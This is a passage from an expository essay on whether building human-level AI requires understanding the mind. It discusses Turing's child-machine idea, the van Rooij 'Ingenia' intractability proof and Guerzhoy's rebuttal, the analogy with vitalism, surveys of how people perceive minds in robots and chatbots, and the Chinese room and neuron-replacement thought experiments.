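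Animal breeders had even less theory. They turned wolves into sheepdogs and dachshunds over more than ten thousand years by letting the animals they liked have puppies. Gregor Mendel published the basic rules of inheritance in 1866, and most biologists ignored them until 1900. But every breeder began with a working animal, so breeding mainly shows that people can *improve* what they don't understand.

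Evolution produced brains through random variation and differences in survival, without any understanding of how they work. Coombs and Trestman (2025), in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, argue that complex brains arose independently in three groups: vertebrates, cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid) and arthropods (such as insects and crabs). That makes it hard to call complex brains a fluke. Human-level reasoning, however, has appeared only once, and only creatures that have it can ask how likely it was, so our having it doesn't show that it was likely. Evolution shows that understanding isn't necessary, but it took more than three billion years and gives little idea of how quickly engineers could do the same.

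Among things people have built without fully understanding them, trained neural networks are the closest to the mind. Engineers can print out every number that training has set inside a language model without knowing which ones make it good at French verbs. Researchers have traced how models do some small tasks, but nobody can explain a whole model. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformers* explains that language models improve predictably as developers add size, data and computing power. The improvement follows power laws, so each doubling cuts the error in predicting text by about the same fraction. The entry adds that this depends on the network's design, because some variants level off. These laws don't predict which abilities will appear along the way, so they are closer to a rule of thumb than to a theory of intelligence.

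*Don't expect AGI anytime soon* reported finding no language model that could reliably say what "it" meant in sentences like "The dog chased the cat but it got away" and "The dog chased the cat but it tripped and fell." Current chatbots handle such sentences easily, and their developers didn't first need a theory of how children learn pronouns.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing guessed that a program able to hold a convincing conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years could write just over a billion digits, provided they discarded nothing. Turing wanted a faster method, and suggested making a machine like a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank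 sheets.

Turing described the search for a good child machine as a kind of evolution. The machine's design corresponds to heredity, changes to the design to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected this search to be faster than natural evolution, because an experimenter who sees a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. He also thought that the teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil. He taught one such machine a few things himself, but admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

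Turing got some of this wrong. Today's networks are much bigger than a billion digits, and the child comparison fails on the amount of schooling because, as *The New Associationism* points out, AI systems train on vastly more data than any human encounters. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) urged AI researchers to make systems that learn from as few examples as people do, partly by giving them models of cause and effect. Developers mostly got further by adding data and computing power instead. Machines may still need more of the human ingredients to learn as efficiently as a child, but that doesn't mean they need them to become capable.

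The second premise is partly true. Builders have to know a process that produces what they want and a way to tell whether it is working. Newcomen could see whether the mine was drying out. An AI developer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, but such checks work much less well for qualities that no one can measure. If nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, nobody can train one to be conscious on purpose or be sure they haven't done so by accident.

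Not understanding the mind doesn't even show that intelligent machines are a long way off. A person who doesn't understand what produces an ability can't say when it will appear, so they have as much reason to expect surprises as delay.

### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have shown that no method of building intelligence could work, whether or not the builders understand it. Unlike many sceptics, they accept that human thinking is a form of computation. They argue that making a human-like system by learning from data is possible in principle but would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

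Their proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can observe as many examples as she likes of situations and of how humans behave in them. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves roughly like a human. For a situation *s*, let *B*ₛ be the set of behaviours a human might show and *B* the set of all possible behaviours. A program that picks at random then behaves like a human with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. Ingenia's program *A* must do better:

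$$\Pr_{s}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

Here *n* is the length of the description of the situation, and ε(*n*) is an advantage that may be small but mustn't shrink too fast as *n* grows. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method that anyone ever invents, and some program that meets the standard is guaranteed to exist. Real engineers can't count on any of this. So van Rooij and colleagues argue that if Ingenia can't succeed, neither can anyone else.

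The proof uses an artificial puzzle, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of *n* ones and zeros, each labelled with a one or a zero, and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, because labels from a good encryption scheme look random to anyone without the key, however simple the scheme. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is "NP-hard", so most computer scientists believe that no method for solving it can be both fast and always right.

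Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. She could treat the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method on them several times, and test each resulting program on fresh examples. If the best one clearly beat a coin toss, she would answer "perfect", and otherwise "chance". This would solve the problem quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so her method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that any AI made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks like a mind in casual tests and fails in careful ones.

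*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that van Rooij and colleagues change what counts as an example partway through their argument. At the start, the examples are records of human behaviour. In the proof, they can be anything a computer could generate quickly, including encrypted nonsense. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore proved that no fast method can learn *every* pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but not that human behaviour is one of the patterns that can't be learned.

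Human behaviour is full of regularities. People who play chess follow the rules, and people who write letters mostly use real words. To show what goes wrong when a proof ignores such structure, Guerzhoy replaced "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. Every step of the proof still holds, which implies that learning to recognise the pictures is impossible in practice, yet neural networks have done it since 2012. The same kind of substitution would "prove" that no computer can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

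Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier in several ways, but they also made it much harder by requiring a method that works on every possible set of examples. Their result therefore doesn't set a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to declaring a particular logic puzzle hopeless because puzzles of that general type are NP-hard.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour does contain unlearnable patterns, since people can carry out any procedure step by step, including encryption. Guerzhoy answers that people have small working memories and do such things on paper. The pattern may be easy to learn if the data include the written steps. Without them, the task is to guess the output of a secret code, which no one should expect a human-like machine to do. A repair would also need to define "human-like" precisely and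 account for learning methods that suit human behaviour better than random patterns. Guerzhoy claims only that the proof leaves open whether human-like AI is possible.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, makes the broader objection that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mostly concern exact and fully general methods as problems grow without limit. This is only partly fair to van Rooij and colleagues, who allow methods that use chance and programs that barely beat guessing. But the point about growth does apply, because a theorem about what happens as situations get longer doesn't give the length at which the trouble starts. Van Rooij and colleagues can therefore treat every success so far as a simple case, but they can't say which success would count against them. Results with text aren't encouraging for their view, since a language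 model usually predicts the next word better when the passage before it is longer.

Evolution also counts against the wider claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable by any means. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argued that if no physical process could produce users of human language in a reasonable time, then either the existence of humans was an exponentially unlikely accident or P ≠ NP, the standard assumption behind these hardness results, is false. This doesn't directly refute the theorem, because evolution wasn't copying human behaviour from examples. Children are an even simpler case, since they learn to behave like humans from a few years of examples, with a head start from their genes. They do this without a method that works on every pattern, and engineers don't need one either.

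*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the proof, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. The same year, van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. Radboud University announced that article in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, where van Rooij says that companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition, however much they spend on training. The announcement doesn't mention Guerzhoy's objection.

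Van Rooij and Guest's separate claim, that building something like a mind wouldn't explain the mind, is more defensible. Guest compares AI models to tide tables, which sailors used to predict high water long before anyone knew what caused it. Some psychologists now use AI systems as models of human thinking. Yovel (2025) defends this practice, arguing that AI can now form human-like representations of what it perceives, which gives researchers a new way to study the processes they want to explain. Salis and Lieto (2026) reply that even human-level performance is no evidence of human-like processing. Their main target is Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Musslick (2025) argues that an opaque model can be a useful stand-in for experimental participants even if it explains nothing. He adds that a model may predict a person's next choice well and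 still behave implausibly when it makes a whole series of choices by itself.

The tide tables also support the opposing view, because they worked and ships' captains relied on them. If the comparison holds, engineers could build machines that solve problems as well as people do without explaining the human mind any further.

Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that nobody can automate the explanation of minds. The strongest evidence against this claim so far is *Closing the Empirical Loop*, which describes an AI system that designed, ran and analysed online psychology experiments and wrote up the results with little human help. One study had 288 participants and took about 17 hours of running time. The system's developers say that creative theory-building, which van Rooij and colleagues care about most, still needs work.

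### The comparison with vitalism

People who think the mind will turn out to be explainable often point to the history of vitalism, the view that living things need a special force beyond physics and chemistry. Vitalism was a respectable position with evidence behind it. In 1891 the biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo and found that each could grow into a complete, smaller larva. Since neither half of a machine cut in two can rebuild the whole, Driesch eventually concluded that something non-mechanical guides the embryo, and named it "entelechy".

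Biologists later explained the result without a vital force. Each cell carries a full copy of the genetic instructions and responds to signals from its neighbours, so a cell that loses its neighbour behaves differently. In 1897, Eduard Buchner showed that yeast juice with no living cells in it can turn sugar into alcohol, a process that Louis Pasteur had tied to life. Vitalism faded over decades as biologists found chemical explanations for one supposed sign of the vital force after another.

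Turing compared the search for the real mind to peeling an onion. When an operation of the brain has a purely mechanical explanation, people tend to say that it isn't the real mind, only a skin to strip off before reaching it. Underneath they find another operation with a mechanical explanation, and strip that off too. Turing asked whether this ever leads to the real mind, or only to a last skin with nothing in it. He didn't claim that this was a convincing argument, and described it as a recitation "tending to produce belief".

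The comparison with vitalism has limits. One success doesn't guarantee another, and people tend to remember the mysteries that scientists solved more than the ones they didn't. Explaining and building also came in a different order. Biologists explained a great deal about cells and still haven't built a living one from simple chemicals, whereas engineers built machines that reason and talk before anyone could explain how they do it. The failure of vitalism is a good reason to doubt that the mind is beyond explanation, but it is weak evidence about whether engineers have to explain the mind before they can build one.

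The philosopher David Chalmers sees a deeper difference. Vitalists doubted that chemistry could do what living bodies do, such as grow, heal and reproduce. Once biologists had explained how bodies do these things, there was nothing left to explain. Consciousness may be different, Chalmers argues, because someone could explain everything the brain does and still ask why any of it comes with an inner experience. Dennett replied that a stubborn vitalist could have said the same about life, admitting that biologists had explained growth and healing but insisting they had left out life itself. Philosophers still disagree about who is right. But Chalmers groups learning with growth and healing, as something scientists can explain by showing how a system does it.

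## Why people link minds to living things

Chalmers distinguishes what a system does from what it feels. Ordinary people make a rougher version of this distinction when they judge whether, and how much, something thinks and feels. Psychologists call these judgments mind perception.

### Feeling and doing

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked website visitors to compare 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a man, a woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot called Kismet. Respondents read that Kismet was a "sociable" robot that picked up people's social signals and responded with its gaze, facial expressions, posture and babbling.

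In each survey, respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one mental capacity, such as feeling pain. They marked which character had more of it and whether the difference was slight or large. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys, which covered 18 capacities and six personal judgments, such as which character people liked more. They then ran a factor analysis, the method Sternberg's team had used to group behaviours.

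The capacities fell into two groups. The researchers called one Experience, which includes hunger, fear, pain and joy. They called the other Agency, which includes self-control, morality, memory and planning. People rated God high on Agency and low on Experience. They rated the robot almost zero on Experience, on a scale from 0 to 1, and somewhat higher on Agency, though far below a human adult.

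Respondents only compared characters with one another, so the robot's score near zero puts it at or near the bottom of the list but doesn't show that people thought it felt nothing. The score therefore doesn't quite support the claim in an Econlib blog post (2017) that most people don't think the robot is conscious at all.

The supplement that Gray and colleagues published has a more useful result for the question of intelligence. It shows how closely the ratings of each capacity followed each dimension, where 1 is a perfect match. These are some of the figures:

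| Capacity | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Memory | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 |

Thought falls almost halfway between the two dimensions. People rated the same characters as good thinkers and as able to feel. Someone who says that a machine can't think may partly mean that it can't feel. That would help explain why so many Americans in 2026 wouldn't say that AI thinks better than a toddler.

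This overlap probably looks larger than it is because most of the characters were humans and animals, among which the good thinkers do tend to have rich feelings. Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman (2017) instead asked people to rate a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities, and found that the capacities fell into three groups, which they called body, heart and mind. People credited the robot with abilities such as remembering and detecting sounds, but not with hunger, pain or guilt. So people are fairly willing to attribute intellectual abilities to a machine when a question clearly separates them from other capacities.

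People are much less comfortable with a machine that feels than with one that plans and acts. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2012) had people read about a supercomputer that could feel, one that could plan and act, or one that could do neither. The feeling computer unsettled people most. Gray and Wegner concluded that people see experience as fundamental to humans and fundamentally missing from machines.

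### Hidden natures

Psychological essentialism is one explanation for why a thing's material matters so much to people. Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed in 1989 that people are "psychological essentialists" about many categories, especially kinds of animal. People assume that a tiger has some hidden inner nature that makes it a tiger and causes its stripes, growl and temper, though hardly anyone can say what this nature is.

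Frank Keil tested the idea by telling children about a raccoon that doctors had dyed, given a white stripe and fitted with a sac of smelly stuff. Kindergartners mostly said it was now a skunk, while older children said it was still a raccoon. But when the doctors turned a coffeepot into a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted that it was a bird feeder. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman found traces of the same thinking in four- and five-year-olds, who said that a dog without its blood and bones would no longer be a dog, but a dog without its fur still would be.

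If people think about minds in this way, a robot that acts like a person would be like the raccoon with the stripe, and nothing it did would convince them that it has a mind. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes a version of this belief among adults, some of whom see flesh and blood as essential for sentience, the capacity to feel. The essentialism experiments were about how people categorize animals, though, so applying their result to minds is an inference.

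Children sometimes attribute minds to robots that they don't consider alive. Jennifer Jipson and Susan Gelman (2007) showed three- to five-year-olds a robotic dog, and the children mostly denied that it ate or grew but were quite willing to say that it could think or feel. In a study by Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012), 90 children and teenagers spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by hidden operators. An experimenter then ordered Robovie into a closet while it protested that it was afraid of the dark. Most participants said afterwards that Robovie was intelligent and had feelings, but few said that it was alive, and many wouldn't call it either living or not living. The 15-year-olds credited it with less of a mind than the 9- and 12-year-olds did.

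People are not simply born with the idea that only living things have minds. Young children know that a robot isn't alive but don't conclude from this that it has no mind. The link seems to grow stronger with age, perhaps because children learn what adults say about machines or come to know more about how machines work. Experience would also reinforce it, since until recently everything that talked, planned or suffered was alive.

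In *The Second Self*, Turkle describes children in the early 1980s arguing about Merlin, an electronic toy that plays tic-tac-toe. One boy accused it of cheating. Another objected that Merlin couldn't cheat because it didn't know what it was doing. Earlier psychologists had found that children decide whether a thing is alive by asking whether it moves by itself, but these children argued about what the toy knew.

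### ELIZA and what followed

The opposite tendency, to see a mind in a machine with very simple inner workings, is called the ELIZA effect, after a 1966 program by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. ELIZA conversed in typed English, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each sentence for keywords, swapped "my" for "your" and returned the sentence to the user. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA returned her statement as a question. When it found no keyword, it produced a stock phrase, such as a request to go on.

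Weizenbaum reported that people confided in ELIZA, and that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He wrote that short exposures to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read understanding into a program's words became known as the ELIZA effect.

Weizenbaum's evidence was mostly anecdotal and doesn't show what ELIZA's users believed. His daughter Miriam has said that he missed the point about his secretary, who needed an outlet for her feelings and wasn't being stupid. Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions that would make ELIZA talk nonsense, as if to protect an illusion, which suggests they had some idea that it was one.

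Chatbots now give far better answers than ELIZA did, and surveys of what people believe about them get very different results depending on the question. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a 2023 survey by Ava Scott and colleagues in which most users attributed at least some consciousness to the language model GPT-3, and also to a robot vacuum cleaner. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT, and about two-thirds gave it at least some possibility of having experiences. That figure includes everyone who didn't choose the lowest answer on the scale, even people who thought it very unlikely. People who used ChatGPT more often were more willing to attribute experiences to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes this pattern.

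Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions a study in which Ali Ladak and colleagues mapped how people see 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Most people seem to allow a small possibility that a chatbot could feel when asked whether it is possible, but to reject the idea when they have to rank the chatbot beside an animal.

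The longest series of figures comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has run in the United States since 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) covers the 2021 and 2023 waves, with 3,500 respondents. In 2021, respondents credited AI with more of a mind than the researchers had predicted, and in 2023 they credited it with even more. They rated its ability to think analytically well above its ability to have feelings. In 2023, about one in five believed that some existing AI system was sentient.

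Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report the next wave, from November and December 2024. Of 1,099 adults, 17% said that sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45% said they didn't and 38% weren't sure. When asked whether sentient AI was possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% weren't sure. The drop from about 20% to 17% is within sampling error, so the share of believers stayed roughly flat while chatbots improved a lot. The team also ran a wave in 2025, but Pauketat's summary doesn't include its results.

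### Responding to a mind while denying that it is there

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* explains that people can treat computers socially without thinking that they have minds. If only about one American in six thinks that sentient AI exists, many of the people who thank a chatbot or apologise to it must not believe that it feels anything.

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people were polite to ordinary desktop computers. Participants took a lesson on a computer and then rated how well it had taught them, using the same computer, a different one, or a sheet of paper. Those who used the same computer gave kinder ratings, much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. When asked, participants denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. Nass thought they were applying social habits without reflection because the computer used words and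 took turns.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler points out that many tourists tremble on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, though they wouldn't step onto it unless they knew it would hold them. The view frightens them whatever they believe about the glass. In the same way, fluent conversation probably triggers the habits people use when talking to each other, and with good reason, since until recently anything that could hold a conversation was a person.

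Some of what people say about minds seems contradictory until it is clear which part of a mind they mean. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) discusses an experiment by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2010), who described a simple robot called Jimmy that could pick out a red box and recoiled from an electric shock. People without training in philosophy were much more willing to say that Jimmy saw red than that he felt pain. They may have taken "seeing" to mean telling colours apart, which the robot did. If so, they were describing an ability, whereas philosophers count seeing red as an experience.

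Someone who says "my chatbot is conscious" may firmly believe it, have a passing impression that it is, be playing a game or be speaking loosely. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) tries to distinguish these cases, because whether the person is mistaken depends on which one applies. Surveys mostly record considered answers and tend to miss the impressions and games, but watching what people do with a chatbot can't show what they believe about it.

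### Which abilities people think need feeling

A person can doubt that machines will ever feel and still expect them to do everything people do, unless that person also thinks some tasks require feeling. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked about this in May 2024. They surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 838 American adults, keeping 825 of the adults after an attention check.

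By subjective experience they meant having an inner perspective on the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. They then listed 13 tasks and asked which ones "require an AI system to have subjective experience" if it is to match or beat a person who is skilled at them. About 280 researchers and 418 members of the public answered. These are the shares who said that a task does require it:

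| Task | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Build up vast wealth through financial decisions | 10% | 20% |
| Compose a song that reaches the US Top 40 | 13% | 24% |
| Write a best-selling novel | 16% | 26% |
| Make a blockbuster film | 19% | 27% |
| Chat online without the other person realising it is an AI | 21% | 31% |
| Develop a new scientific theory that significantly advances a field | 25% | 31% |
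| Help run a political campaign | 20% | 33% |
| Teach | 23% | 38% |
| Compose music that evokes a specific set of complex emotions | 27% | 46% |
| Make a film that moves the respondent to tears and laughter | 30% | 51% |
| Write a book that captures the complexity of the human condition | 34% | 56% |
| Make fair sentencing decisions as a judge | 33% | 61% |
| Give emotional support and guidance as a therapist | 43% | 68% |

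The public was more likely than the researchers to say that each task required experience, but both groups ranked the tasks in much the same order. The ranking had little to do with how much intellect a task takes. Producing a major scientific theory is among the most demanding tasks on the list, yet only 31% of the public thought it required experience, the same share as for chatting online. The public tended to think experience was needed for comforting people, judging them fairly and moving them emotionally.

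The wording of the arts questions makes this especially clear. Only 26% of the public thought that writing a novel that sells requires having experiences, but 56% thought so of writing a book that captures the human condition and makes the reader empathise deeply with its characters. Anyone can check whether a novel sells, but whether it moves a reader depends partly on what the reader believes about its author. Someone who would feel cheated by a machine's love story therefore has a reason to say "requires" that is unrelated to whether a machine could write one.

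Dreksler and colleagues also asked the public and researchers for the earliest year in which an AI system would more likely than not have each of eight capacities. They defined intelligence as "capable of achieving goals in a wide variety of environments", which is very close to Legg and Hutter's definition. On that definition, 59% of the public thought AI was already intelligent in 2024, compared with 40% of the researchers, and only 6% of the public said it never would be. But 52% of the public said AI would never have emotions, compared with 26% of the researchers, and 47% said it would never feel pleasure or pain, compared with 21% of the researchers.

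The 6% is well below the share of people, about a fifth, who tell pollsters that machines will never be more intelligent than humans. The questions differ, since achieving goals in a wide range of situations is a lower bar than surpassing people. Still, the gap suggests that some people who answer "never" are thinking of something other than problem-solving, probably the capacity to feel.

Asked about subjective experience itself, members of the public gave a median 5% chance that an AI system had it in 2024 and a 60% chance that one would by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1% and 70%. The public gave a median 25% chance that no AI system would ever have it, compared with 10% among the researchers.

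These answers have some weaknesses. Only about half of each group said that consciousness requires subjective experience, although philosophers usually treat the two as the same thing, so respondents may not all have had the intended meaning in mind. Only 6% of the invited researchers took part, although the email revealed only that the topic was AI, which should have reduced bias in who responded. The public sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys.

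Pauketat and colleagues tested how using Prolific affects such results by giving the 2024 AIMS survey to 1,510 Prolific users as well as to their usual sample. The Prolific users were more educated and less religious, and 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the usual sample. Yet only 11% thought sentient AI existed, compared with 17%, and they credited AI with less of a mind overall. So the American public probably sees a little more mind in AI than Dreksler's respondents did. It is unknown whether the public also thinks more tasks require experience.

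At least one task on the list has since become a fair test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time and then say which was the human. People picked the language model GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person. Anyone who thought that a convincing chat required experience now has to conclude either that GPT-4.5 has experiences or that the task never needed them. The second conclusion is more plausible, because GPT-4.5 learned from a vast amount of human conversation, which explains its success whether or not it feels anything.

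## Arguments that intelligence requires a living body

Most people who link minds to living things have never had to give a reason, but some philosophers and scientists have argued for the link in detail. *AI and Consciousness* names six prominent thinkers who believe conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all: the neuroscientist Anil Seth, the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith, Ned Block and John Searle, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Doubts about whether AI can be conscious don't settle what it will be able to do. There are also arguments that a machine can't understand anything, or that it will always fail at certain tasks, but only the arguments about tasks give a reason to expect AI progress to stop.

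### Does the material matter?

Most of these thinkers are arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. A mousetrap is anything that catches mice, whether it uses a spring or glue. Similarly, a functionalist might say that pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature flinch, protect the wound and want the state to end. Hilary Putnam, who developed the view in the 1960s, pointed out that an octopus can presumably feel pain, although its brain looks nothing like a human one. He concluded that pain cannot be a single kind of brain state. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that the same mental state or ability can exist in different materials.

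William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that neuroscientists routinely compare brain areas across species, which would make little sense if the same mental function had a completely different physical basis in each animal. Octopus neurons also use many of the same chemical signals as human ones. Putnam's example of octopus pain therefore shows at most that pain can occur in a differently arranged nervous system, and every nervous system consists of living cells. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro added that two things count as different realizations only if they do the same job in relevantly different ways. A corkscrew with levers and one that you simply pull are different realizations, but a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not.

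Computers can add, translate and play chess, so these abilities don't require a living body. It is harder to tell whether consciousness does, because researchers have no agreed test that would show whether it exists in anything except animals.

Functionalists who think the mind works by computing can also appeal to a result by Alan Turing. In 1936 he described a simple kind of machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and proved that one such machine can do the work of any other when given the other's rules on its tape. Every ordinary computer is a machine of this kind, except that its memory is limited. If thinking is a step-by-step procedure, a large enough computer can carry it out.

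Turing's result that a computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure doesn't show that thinking is such a procedure. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), points out that some processes have no exact step-by-step equivalent, including ones that vary continuously, depend on chance or magnify tiny differences. A computer can only approximate these, though an approximation may be enough to reproduce ability. A weather model can't predict next month's weather in London, but it can produce a month of realistic weather. Likewise, a good enough model of a woman's brain would drift away from what she would have thought next, but could still produce thoughts as sensible as hers. Nobody can run such a model today, and AI developers aren't trying to, so this shows at most that known physics sets no obvious barrier to intelligence without a living body.

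### The Chinese room

In 1980 Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle can't read Chinese, but the rulebook tells him which characters to send back based on the shapes of the ones he receives, and his answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle argued that he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and since he doesn't understand Chinese, running a program can't be enough to make a computer understand it either.

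He later put the reasoning into steps:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols according to their shape.
2. Minds have thoughts that mean something.
3. Handling symbols according to their shape isn't enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program isn't enough to give anything a mind.

David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument that a program can't produce a mind because it is only symbols. A recipe is only a list of symbols, and no list of symbols is crumbly, but a cook who follows the recipe gets a crumbly cake. Likewise, a program on paper may have no meaning in it, but a running program is a physical process, and Searle would need a separate argument to show that this process can't produce meaning. Daniel Dennett doubted that minds have meaning in Searle's sense. He thought that if a creature's inner states reliably guide it around the world, those states have all the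 meaning there is.

The claim that handling symbols can't produce meaning has drawn the most replies. According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system, and the man, rulebook and notes together may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. In the same way, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would then have two separate sets of abilities in one head. If someone asked him in English whether he understood Chinese, he would say no, but if they asked in Chinese, he would say yes and back it up by discussing Chinese novels.

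The robot reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that connecting the room to cameras and arms would link the characters for "hamburger" to real hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera signals would reach him inside the room only as more symbols.

Dennett thought the Chinese room story persuades people because it leaves out how much work the man in the room would have to do. A large language model does something like a trillion multiplications and additions to produce one word. Doing one per second without sleep, the man would need more than 30,000 years per word. Few people can have reliable intuitions about what would be going on in a process like that.

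Searle called his view biological naturalism. He held that brains cause consciousness much as stomachs cause digestion. Anything else with a mind would, in his view, need causal powers equal to a brain's, but he didn't insist that it be alive. He accepted that machines can think, because he regarded people as machines.

Searle's conclusion concerns understanding and, in his later work, consciousness. It puts no limit on performance, because his Chinese room thought experiment starts with a room that answers as well as a native speaker. A reader who accepts his conclusion therefore has no reason to expect a chatbot to give worse answers. Bender, in her later argument about form and meaning, did predict failures.

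### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle also remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave anyone drenched, and asked why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. Seth makes the same comparison and explains that a simulated storm leaves everyone dry because rain is made of water, and a computer simulating the weather produces none.

In *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer argues that some simulations do the real thing. A simulated calculator really adds, and people can really play games on a simulated Atari console. The question is then whether thinking is like adding, or like raining, which a simulation doesn't really do.

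In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block suggested asking whether a process takes place whenever a machine carries out all the computations that describe it. Freezing does not, because a computer can go through every computation involved in water turning to ice while nothing gets cold. But Block thinks there is a good case that a machine doing all the computations involved in reasoning is reasoning. He thinks nobody knows yet whether consciousness is like freezing.

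Carroll objected that an accurately simulated person in the simulated storm would say that she was wet. Seth replies in his paper that she supports the objection only if she feels something, which presupposes that computation is enough for experience. He is right, but the storm comparison presupposes the opposite, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already agree with him.

The comparison with sums fits problem-solving better. A program that beats someone at chess has really won the game. AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it. Seth largely accepts this. He writes that intelligence is mostly about doing, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may count as real intelligence.

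### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists have their own thought experiment, in which a surgeon replaces one of a woman's brain cells with a silicon device that gives the same output as the cell for every possible input. She notices nothing. The surgeon continues, cell by cell, until her brain is all silicon. Since every device does what the old cell did, she talks and acts as before, and she still says her coffee smells good. Seth traces the idea to 1980, and Hans Moravec and Chalmers later made it famous.

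Chalmers argued in 1995 that if a surgeon replaced a patient's brain cells one by one with silicon parts that worked the same way, the resulting brain would be as conscious as the original. He found the alternatives hard to believe. If the patient's experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single cell would have to be the cause, and that seems far too small a change. If it faded gradually, the patient would at some stage have only faint experiences but sincerely report vivid ones, although nothing was wrong with their reasoning.

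Block replied that this begs the question. If consciousness depends on the brain's material or mechanism, it would fade, and she couldn't report the loss because the devices determine everything she says. Seth adds that people don't always notice when their experience changes.

Other critics doubt that a silicon device could match a neuron. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use as a signal. It passes straight through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found in 2023 that some neurons may fire partly to keep harmful by-products of their metabolism from building up, which would tie the signal to the cell's upkeep.

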